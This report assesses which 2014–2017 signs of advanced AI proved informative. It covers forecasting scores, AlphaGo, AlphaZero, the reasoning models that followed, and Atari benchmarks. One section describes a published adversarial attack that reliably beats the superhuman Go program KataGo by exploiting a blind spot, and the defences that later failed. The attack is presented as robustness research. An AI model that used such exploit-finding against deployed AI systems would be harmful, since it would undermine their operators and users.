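# Which 2014 to 2017 warning signs of advanced AI turned out to be informative

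## What people watched for between 2014 and 2017, and how to score it

Between 2014 and 2017, many people inside and outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) thought it had begun to move quickly. They cited achievements such as a program that could beat the best players of the board game Go, software that labelled photographs as well as people do, and cars that drove themselves. In this report, a *sign* is an achievement or trend that someone named, beforehand or at the time, as evidence that advanced AI was getting closer. About ten years on, enough has happened to check which signs were worth watching.

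### The setting

The excitement began with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network produces the right outputs. In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years much of the field had switched to the method. White House officials and staff from across the US government wrote the official account, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It attributes the boom to large data sets, better learning algorithms that could use them, and computers powerful enough to run those algorithms. It also notes that the pace had surprised AI experts.

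Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Russell's explanation was that several applications had become good enough to sell, and once that happens, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which pays for more research.

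Public alarm came at about the same time. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people and how hard they would be to control. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued warnings that year, and in early 2015 AI researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss the future and safety of their field.

Most specialists still thought human-level AI was a long way off. Muehlhauser put most weight on a survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, which asked when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser's own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years. The White House officials agreed with what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a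 system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) was at least decades away.

So people looked for earlier warning signs. The White House officials asked researchers which milestones would show that AGI was coming and published the answers, and in a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers predicted dates for 32 tasks. But the same officials, in a footnote, called it "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine solve one task and imagine machines with much broader abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign would ever convince everyone that AGI was near. The main dispute in nearly every case from the period is whether success at one hard task is good evidence of success at others.

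### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems are now general-purpose models. Each is a single trained system, usually a large language model, that handles many kinds of task, including conversation, translation, programming and research mathematics. Their progress is clearest in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the AI company OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. It also reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof, which is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, with Anthropic's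 model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate checks on it and found no errors.

People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, partly because they define it differently. It is much easier to agree that capable general-purpose models have arrived, and that is a fairer outcome to score the old signs against.

### How far a sign should move anyone

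A *leading indicator* is a measure that changes before the outcome one cares about, which gives time to act. Many impressive achievements don't qualify because they appear with the outcome or after it. A *false alarm* is a sign that appears without the expected progress, and a *miss* is progress that arrives without the sign.

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on how much a sign is worth. It is the probability of seeing the sign if advanced AI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if advanced AI is far off. Take an invented example. A sign has a 60% chance of appearing if advanced AI is near and a 30% chance if it is far off, so its ratio is 2. Someone who starts out 25% confident that advanced AI is near holds odds of 1 to 3. Seeing the sign multiplies those odds by 2, which gives 2 to 3, or 40%. Counting cases gives the same answer:

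| Invented example, 1,000 imagined cases | Sign appears | Sign stays absent |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is near (250 cases) | 150 | 100 (misses) |
| Advanced AI is far off (750 cases) | 225 (false alarms) | 525 |

The sign appears in 375 cases, and advanced AI is near in 150 of them, or 40%. If the sign stays absent, as in the right-hand column, the same person should lower their estimate from 25% to 16% (100 cases out of 625). Someone who updates only when signs appear will drift towards believing that advanced AI is near, whether or not it is.

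The calculation doesn't include how hard or startling the achievement was. Suppose a spectacular achievement has a 95% chance of happening if advanced AI is near and a 90% chance if it is far off. The ratio of those chances is barely above 1, so the achievement should move someone who put the probability that advanced AI is near at 25% to about 26%.

Disputes over a sign are often about the bottom half of that fraction, the chance of seeing the sign if dangerous AI is still far off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the proof "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign". Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should carry over to anything whose results can definitely be tested, including the work of improving AI. If he is right, the proof would have been unlikely in a world where dangerous AI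 was still far off. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. In that case a proof was fairly likely whether or not dangerous AI was near, and the ratio is close to 1. On either reading, the proof is correct and remarkable.

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, because advanced AI arrives only once. A likelihood ratio for a real sign is therefore a judgement. Writing the ratio down at least forces people to say how likely they think the sign would be if they were wrong.

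Where forecasters did give probabilities, the *Brier score* grades them. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to Williams, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof makes the outcome 1, so that forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very poor. If no further problem had been solved, it would have scored 0.01. One question is far too few to judge a forecaster, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

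Brier scores also mislead when the questions differ in difficulty. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 follow-up to the timelines study, Muehlhauser points out that people who forecast sports or the weather may score better than people who forecast new social movements only because they picked easier subjects. Most signs from 2014 to 2017 need a rougher method than Brier scores because whoever named them gave no probability.

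### Timetable, carry-over and warning value

The *timetable* question is whether the ability itself advanced when people expected. High accuracy would be too much to expect here. The White House officials cited a 2012 review of old technology forecasts and summarized it as finding that forecasts more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". The signs of 2014 to 2017 are now nine to twelve years old, so they are around that limit.

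Mullins, who wrote that review, later reached a less pessimistic result. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) collected 769 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects including population, energy and technology, and was able to analyse 423 of them. A forecast usually passed if the event fell within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years in either direction. Forecasts at every range did better than an uninformed guess, and accuracy did not differ between ranges. This weakens the coin-flip remark but does not refute it, because the mix of subjects was different and it is hard to say how well an uninformed guess would do. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by its answer to that last question.

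Another reason to score dates separately from everything else is that a person can correctly predict what will happen but be badly wrong about the year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods such as trend lines were best at predicting when.

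*Carry-over* measures whether the technique or pattern behind the sign reappeared in later general-purpose models. *Warning value* measures whether seeing the sign gave an observer good reason to change their expectations in the direction that proved right.

Two older cases show how the answers can differ. The first is chess. Muehlhauser recounts in a companion history of AI forecasts that some of the earliest AI researchers believed whoever worked out the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. In 1957 one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions on special-purpose chips and scoring them with rules that its makers had tuned for chess. Today's language models owe very little to those methods, and the match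 was a false alarm for anyone who took it as proof that general AI was near.

Machine translation was late too. The White House officials described early predictions about it as wildly optimistic and judged in 2016 that it had become usable only in the previous several years. But advances in translation carried over strongly to other language tasks. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of translation research at Google in 2017. Despite the decades of missed deadlines, someone who saw translation improve in those years and concluded that computers would soon get much better at language in general would have been right.

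The definition of warning value uses the word "justify" to exclude luck. Someone might have seen a clever robot in 2015, concluded from it that advanced AI was close, and felt vindicated when language models arrived. If the robot's methods had nothing to do with language models, and robots like it would have appeared whether or not advanced AI was close, that person's view moved in the right direction for no good reason. Warning value also depends on what the observer already believed. A result that should have changed the mind of someone who was sure AGI was centuries away might have given Muehlhauser, whose interval was 10 to 120 years, almost no reason to change his.

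### The trouble with hindsight

The transformer paper was one of thousands of machine-learning papers from 2017, but in 2026 it is easy to trace Claude back to it and wonder how people missed it. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting also pick their examples with hindsight. People who think such forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and people who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly. The obvious way to avoid this is to start from the signs people named at the time, including the embarrassing ones.

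Even then, vague wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that played excellent chess, so the same forecast can be scored as right or badly wrong depending on how generous the reader is. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) recommend that, before checking a forecast, the reader settle on the most reasonable version of it that could turn out false. They also warn against the debater's trick of broadening an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own.

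Credentials are not much help either. Armstrong and colleagues saw no difference between experts and non-experts in their predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They also compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which the founders of AI set out what they hoped to achieve, with criticisms by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many in the field disliked. Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth, even though the founders deserved more trust by every reasonable standard of the time.

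They also suggest asking whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently, a test that suits signs as well as forecasts. If a sign pointed the right way only because one company happened to pick a particular project in a particular year, the people who trusted it were mostly lucky.

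## AlphaGo's victories at Go, 2015 to 2017

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, Go was the obvious next test for computers, but a win looked far off. Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*, quotes a New York Times article from that summer: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go".

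By 2014, guesses about when a program would beat top human Go players had come down to about ten years. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that the program Zen had reached the level of a very strong amateur by 2012, and that Go programs were gaining about one dan (a rank for strong players) per year. If that rate continued, he wrote, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". For *The Mystery of Go* (2014), an article in WIRED, Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap, a slightly easier feat than beating the world champion. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic.

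In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) predicted that Go programs would eventually match the best humans, but gave no date. They wrote that the programs had improved rapidly after about 2005 but more slowly in the few years before the paper.

### The matches

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built the program that ended the wait.

| Date | Opponent | AlphaGo's result |
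|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | Won 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | Won 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Leading professionals, in online games | Won 60–0 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | Won 3–0 |

DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result quiet until January 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described both the program and the match. An updated version of AlphaGo played the online games, which were unofficial (Morris, 2017, in Fortune).

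The Lee Sedol match was the one the public saw. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts its best-known moment, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it, and DeepMind's engineers found that the program had put the chance of a human choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own led AlphaGo to make a series of bad moves.

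### How AlphaGo chose a move

No computer can play Go by checking every possibility. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach. This works because a decent scoring formula for chess is easy to write, starting with the value of the pieces. In Go, a single stone is worth little by itself and its value depends on all the other stones, so nobody had managed to write a good formula.

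The programs of 2014 got around this with *Monte Carlo tree search*. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, such a program plays out many random games from a position, counts how often each side wins, and then explores the promising moves more deeply. This method brought programs to strong amateur level.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that guided it. DeepMind prepared the program in four steps:

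1. A *policy network* learned to predict the moves of strong human players, from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of that network played against its own earlier versions. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error in which a program is rewarded for good results. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
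3. A *value network* learned to look at a position and predict the winner, using 30 million positions from the copy's games against itself. Each position came from a different game, because a network trained on whole human games had simply memorized who won them.
4. The tree search combined these parts during play.

At each position in the search, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest total of two numbers:

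Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the lines already explored through that move, P is the probability the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search adds to Q a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), which favors moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. For a move with a P of 0.4, P/(1 + N) falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after three visits. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout to the end of the game, and used that score to update Q for the moves that led there. After thousands of these updates, it played the move it had visited most.

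Without search, the network from step 2 won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games per move. An earlier network trained only to imitate humans won 11%.

Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov in chess, because it chose and judged them better. Strong chess programs have hand-tuned rules for things like pawn structure and king safety, which don't exist outside chess. AlphaGo had some hand-written Go features too, but they made little difference, since the policy network still predicted 55.7% of human moves when given only the raw board and the recent moves.

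### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

DeepMind then removed most of what was specific to humans or to Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no hand-written features beyond the rules. The new system merged the policy and value networks into one and dropped the quick playouts.

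It could learn from nothing because a network that looks ahead plays better than the same network without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and used tree search to pick each move in games against itself. Training then adjusted the network to agree with what the search had concluded, which made the next round of search stronger, and so on. In symbols, training reduced this quantity:

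(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual winner, z, and the network's prediction, v. The second penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and the search's, π. The last penalizes extreme connection weights, θ, to keep the network from memorizing.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with 4 of Google's AI chips, while the earlier version used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it at Go.

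"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017) also reported how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Without look-ahead, the same network was rated 3,055, a little below the version that beat Fan Hui, so most of the margin over humans came from computation during play.

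In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero. The program dropped the remaining techniques that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws, and used nearly identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It searched 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

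In 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that a program able to learn any game from its rules would be "a big step toward the real goal of artificial intelligence research", but that no learning method had truly succeeded at it. AlphaZero did so three and a half years later, at least for three hard board games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong. It was general only in a limited sense. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go, and AlphaZero needed the exact rules of each game to simulate millions of games.

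### How people read it at the time

Yudkowsky was among the most alarmed. When DeepMind published the Fan Hui result in January 2016, he wrote that it was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue or robotic cars. In 2017 he explained that AlphaGo seemed to him to use fairly general techniques aimed at one game, so its success was evidence that existing AI techniques would go further towards generality than expected. He thought Deep Blue had mostly taught people that chess was easier than it looked, since a machine could win with techniques that were hard to use elsewhere. He didn't think AlphaGo's method itself would scale up to AGI.

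Yudkowsky's second argument was that if people have some powerful general-purpose way of learning that machines would struggle to match, it should have shown up in expert Go. AlphaGo won anyway, so he lowered his opinion of what the human cortex does. This argument is weaker than the first, because people could have said the same about chess in 1997, and presumably about checkers before that. It needs some reason to think AlphaGo played Go in a more brain-like way than Deep Blue played chess, which leads back to the first argument.

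Bostrom was calmer. *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted from WIRED, quotes him as saying that the underlying technology was "very much continuous" with several years of earlier work. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, likewise describes AlphaGo as an assembly of fairly standard pieces. This supports Yudkowsky's view, because if DeepMind had needed an exotic new idea that suited only Go, the win would have been weak evidence about the rest of the field's methods.

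The best objection was that AlphaGo only showed what could be done in an unusually convenient setting. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in 2017 after the Ke Jie match. Go has no luck or hidden information, the legal moves form a short list, games are brief, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and the final score is beyond dispute. Millions of recorded human games were also available to learn from. Very few real tasks have all of these properties. Silver and colleagues agreed in part, noting that the rules of Go suited the kind of neural network they had used.

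If Yudkowsky was right, the family of methods behind AlphaGo should have turned up fairly soon in much more general systems, whereas if Karpathy was right, it should have stayed limited to tasks with simulators and clear scores.

### What came back, and when

For several years, developments in AI favoured the sceptics. From 2018 to about 2022, general-purpose models came mainly from training networks to predict text, which involves no opponent, search, or winning and losing. Developers began using reinforcement learning in chatbots around 2022, mainly to produce answers that people liked better.

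Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Raschka (2026) says in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models are *reasoning models* of this kind or offer a reasoning mode.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in its paper on the model DeepSeek-R1. For an early version, the researchers took a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and training made the solutions that scored above the batch's average more likely and the others less likely. On a hard American school mathematics contest, the model's score rose from about 16% to over 70%.

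This looks a lot like AlphaGo's second step, except that DeepSeek did not use a value network. DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's tree search but gave it up, explaining that text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game and that it could not train a model to evaluate unfinished reasoning reliably.

DeepMind's AlphaProof did reuse nearly all of AlphaGo's method. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A network proposes steps and estimates how promising they are, a tree search explores them, and successful proofs become training data. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and DeepMind published the full method in November 2025. By then general language models had overtaken it. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad while writing in ordinary English.

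| Part of AlphaGo | DeepSeek-R1 | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Learning first from human examples | Yes, from general text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on results a program can check | Yes | Yes |
| More computation when answering | Yes, as longer written reasoning | Yes |
| Network that judges unfinished work | No | Yes |
| Tree search | No | Yes |
| Playing against itself as an opponent | No | No |

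Today's models most resemble the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which first copied people and then improved by trial and error. In 2017 that method looked crude, because AlphaGo Zero had just shown that human examples were unnecessary in Go and even a handicap. Someone could reasonably have concluded that future systems would learn from scratch, but that has so far been wrong for general-purpose models.

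The likely reason is that an untrained program gets useful feedback more often in Go than in mathematics. Two programs placing stones at random will still finish a game, and one of them will win, so they can learn from the result. A program that writes random letters will almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it has to be fairly competent before it can learn from trial and error. Programs gained that competence by learning to predict text.

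Karpathy's list of conveniences therefore held up well as a guide to where the method would work. Reinforcement learning returned first in mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong and a computer can often check them. Sceptics overlooked how much valuable work has that property or can be given it. Yudkowsky's broad claim that existing techniques would go further towards generality than people thought also held up, but most of the generality came from text prediction, which nobody could have foreseen from the AlphaGo result.

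Hassabis (2026) claims in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo heralded the modern era of AI and signalled that its techniques were ready for real scientific problems. As DeepMind's chief executive, he is not a neutral judge. He still wants to bring back the parts of AlphaGo that general models lack, and tree search may yet return to them. In an interview with CMSWire, he named AlphaGo as an example of the hybrid systems that interest him, which combine neural networks with methods like tree search, and suggested that AI may need something beyond existing methods to discover new knowledge.

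### What "superhuman" covered

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat the best Go programs that has little to do with playing Go well. They targeted KataGo, a free program modeled on AlphaZero and far stronger than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

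The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A casual club player would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other top programs it had not been trained against.

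KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but this didn't fully solve the problem. In 2024 a follow-up study tested three defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network. Each stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

Nobody has run this attack on AlphaGo, which DeepMind retired after the Ke Jie match, but there were hints of similar gaps. AlphaGo Zero learned surprisingly late to handle "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A program that learns from games against itself gets very good at the positions that arise in those games, but it may play very badly in positions that a sensible opponent would never aim for.

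The program was "superhuman" in the sense that it won matches against people who were trying to play good Go, but it did not understand the game better than people in every respect. This limitation is a reason not to treat a match result as evidence of reliability. The wins were still just as much a sign that AI was progressing, since later systems have also combined very high ability with odd failures.

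### Did AlphaGo help cause what followed?

A warning sign can also cause what it seems to predict, and AlphaGo got the attention of governments. Two days after the Lee Sedol match ended in Seoul, South Korea announced about $860 million of AI funding over five years, and President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie lost, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". Ke Jie's loss can't have prompted the plan, because a plan of that size takes longer than two months to write, but the match against Lee Sedol might have contributed.

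The effect on companies is clearest within Go. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists heavy spending by large corporations as one of the forces behind the programs' improvement from early 2016, and probably earlier in private. For AI in general, much of the money came before AlphaGo's victories became public. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders announced the company with a billion dollars in pledges in December 2015, a month before the public heard about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Ilya Sutskever, one of those founders, was also an author of the first AlphaGo paper, so he could have brought ideas from AlphaGo directly to OpenAI. But he was already a leading figure in neural networks, and the text-prediction models that mattered most grew out of work on language.

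AlphaGo probably sped up AI progress somewhat, most of all in China, though it seems unlikely that language models would have arrived much later without it. Helping to cause later progress would not have made it a worse warning, because an observer in 2016 who expected the match to attract money and talent had another good reason to expect faster progress.

### How AlphaGo scores

The 2014 forecasts for Go were much too late. Coulom predicted ten years, but it took about a year and a half if the win over Fan Hui counts. Bostrom predicted that a program would beat the world champion in a decade, and one did in under three years even if only the win over Ke Jie counts. Both forecasts missed by far more than the Mullins test allows. A 2007 forecast passes the test. Levinovitz reports that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, also guessed about ten years. His timing was nearly perfect,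 but he expected the winning program to use chess-style search and thought Monte Carlo methods wouldn't play a significant role.

Bostrom's trend line failed because both the methods and the resources behind Go programs changed. According to computer-go.info, Go programmers started to consider deep neural networks only in late 2014, and then a very rich company joined in. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. The neural-network results of late 2014 were a better leading indicator than the one-dan-a-year trend for the few people who were reading them. As early as May 2014, a commenter on a blog's excerpt from *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go, and added that this approach would not match the best programs.

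A substantial part of AlphaGo's approach carried over to today's leading AI models, but only about eight years after the Lee Sedol match. Reinforcement learning on results that can be checked is now central to these models, as is using extra computation when the model answers. Tree search, the value network and learning from scratch have mostly not become central.

AlphaGo was an informative warning sign, though less so than the most excited observers thought. Its methods were general enough that success was more likely if advanced AI was fairly close. But Go suited computers so well that a company with Google's resources might well have won by 2016 even if advanced AI had been 50 years away. A likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2 seems about right, which would have raised a 25% probability that advanced AI was fairly close to between 33% and 40%. The sign also didn't depend on one company's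 choices, since Facebook was working on Go with neural networks at the same time and someone would probably have succeeded within a few years. An observer who updated that much in 2016 was right to do so, but would have been wrong to assume that the first general-purpose models would be game players.

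## Atari, StarCraft and other video games

About a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind published a program that taught itself to play dozens of Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. A single method that works for boxing, pinball and space battles looks more like general intelligence than mastery of Go, which a program can achieve with methods that work nowhere else. Atari games also keep score, so researchers could plot progress from year to year. One of them published forecasts with probabilities and later graded them himself, so readers can check how good the forecasts were and, separately, whether the trend was worth forecasting.

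### DeepMind's 2015 program and its score

DeepMind's program, DQN (short for deep Q-network), was given only the screen and the score, not the rules or what the joystick did. DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games but trained a new copy from scratch on each, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, so a copy that had learned pinball could not play boxing.

For every possible action, the network estimated Q, the total points the program could expect from then on. After each action, training moved the estimate for that action towards

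r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the points just scored, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Over many repetitions, credit for a reward moves back to the actions that led to it.

This method fails when points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. Random joystick movements almost never get that far, so the reward r stays at zero and the program has nothing to learn from. DQN did no better than random play on this game.

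Since every game counts points differently, researchers converted the results to a human-normalized score:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the program 2,200, the program's human-normalized score is 200%. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage (2018) prefers the median across games to the mean, because a few enormous scores can distort the mean.

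The human baseline was a professional game tester. *Atari early* (Grace 2020) quotes DeepMind's description, in which the tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each with the sound off. A quick search found higher human scores online for a few of the games. A score of 100% therefore roughly matches a capable newcomer's, and a score of 400% doesn't mean four times the skill.

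### A trend that someone forecast

Brundage, an AI policy researcher then at Oxford, thought general game playing was one of the better measures of learning across different domains, though still a partial one. In the spring of 2016 he drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the best Atari results so far, and predicted a median score between 190% and 250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 he reported that the results in two new DeepMind papers were roughly at the bottom and top of that range. According to the 2018 review, however, the 2016 record was about 250% for programs with settings tuned to each game, but about 150% for programs that used the same settings on every game, so the first forecast was too high by that stricter standard.

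For 2017 he attached probabilities. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs, helped him judge the results.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Result | Result with 2016-like computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | False |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | False |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | False |
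| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | False |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft tournament program | 60% | False | Not assessed |

A DeepMind system, Ape-X, reached a median of 434%, which was within even the narrower range. No program reliably met the target on Montezuma's Revenge by the deadline. One run of a 2016 program had scored well above 120%, but the result was not reproducible. OpenAI beat the average human score on the game in October 2018, ten months after the deadline. In the annual StarCraft tournament, the best program that used deep learning came fourth.

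Across all his 2017 forecasts, including ones on speech recognition and transfer learning, Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. He included a side forecast that he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. All his errors came from expecting too much. He noticed that he did well when he extended a measured trend, and badly when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. The three forecasts from the Atari trend score 0.12 on their own, but two of them concern the same number, so they are weaker evidence of skill than three separate successes would be.

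### How much of the trend was spending

The table's right-hand column reflects a reservation Bellemare had about Ape-X. That system ran hundreds of copies of a game at once and sent the most useful experiences to a central learner. For each game, it used roughly a hundred times as much play as Rainbow, another 2017 DeepMind system. Rainbow combined several recent improvements to DQN, ran on ordinary hardware and had a median score of 223%. Bellemare told Brundage that, for the same computing power, none of the three trend forecasts had come true, and that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

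Scoring those forecasts as false raises their Brier score from 0.12 to 0.45. The overall score rises from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%. So whether Brundage forecast well in 2017 depends on a condition he didn't write down.

The best median score rose from about 150% to 434% that year. With similar resources it would have risen to 223%, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came with the extra computing. That part wasn't due to spending alone, because Ape-X also introduced new ideas, mainly about how to use many computers at once.

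Some of the rise in Atari scores came from spending more on computing. This was informative because many methods stop improving however much computing they get, while the methods used on Atari kept improving. At the time, the effect of spending looked like a flaw in the measure, since people followed the scores to find out whether researchers were getting better at making machines learn. Over the following years, developers of general-purpose models spent vastly more on training and got much more capable systems. An observer who had separated the Atari gains due to better ideas from those due to spending would therefore have known to watch budgets as well as papers. However, the trend was no evidence that spending would achieve so much more with text than with games.

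### Did a program ever beat "all Atari games"?

In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game specific knowledge". The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, although only about 20 people answered each version of the question.

In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. Grace judged that this probably met the survey's Atari milestone, six years before the date by which the experts had given it a 50% chance. Hundreds of Atari games exist, but other researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 that met some basic conditions, so a method that handles all 57 should handle most of the rest. The survey also asked only whether the task was "feasible", meaning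 that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

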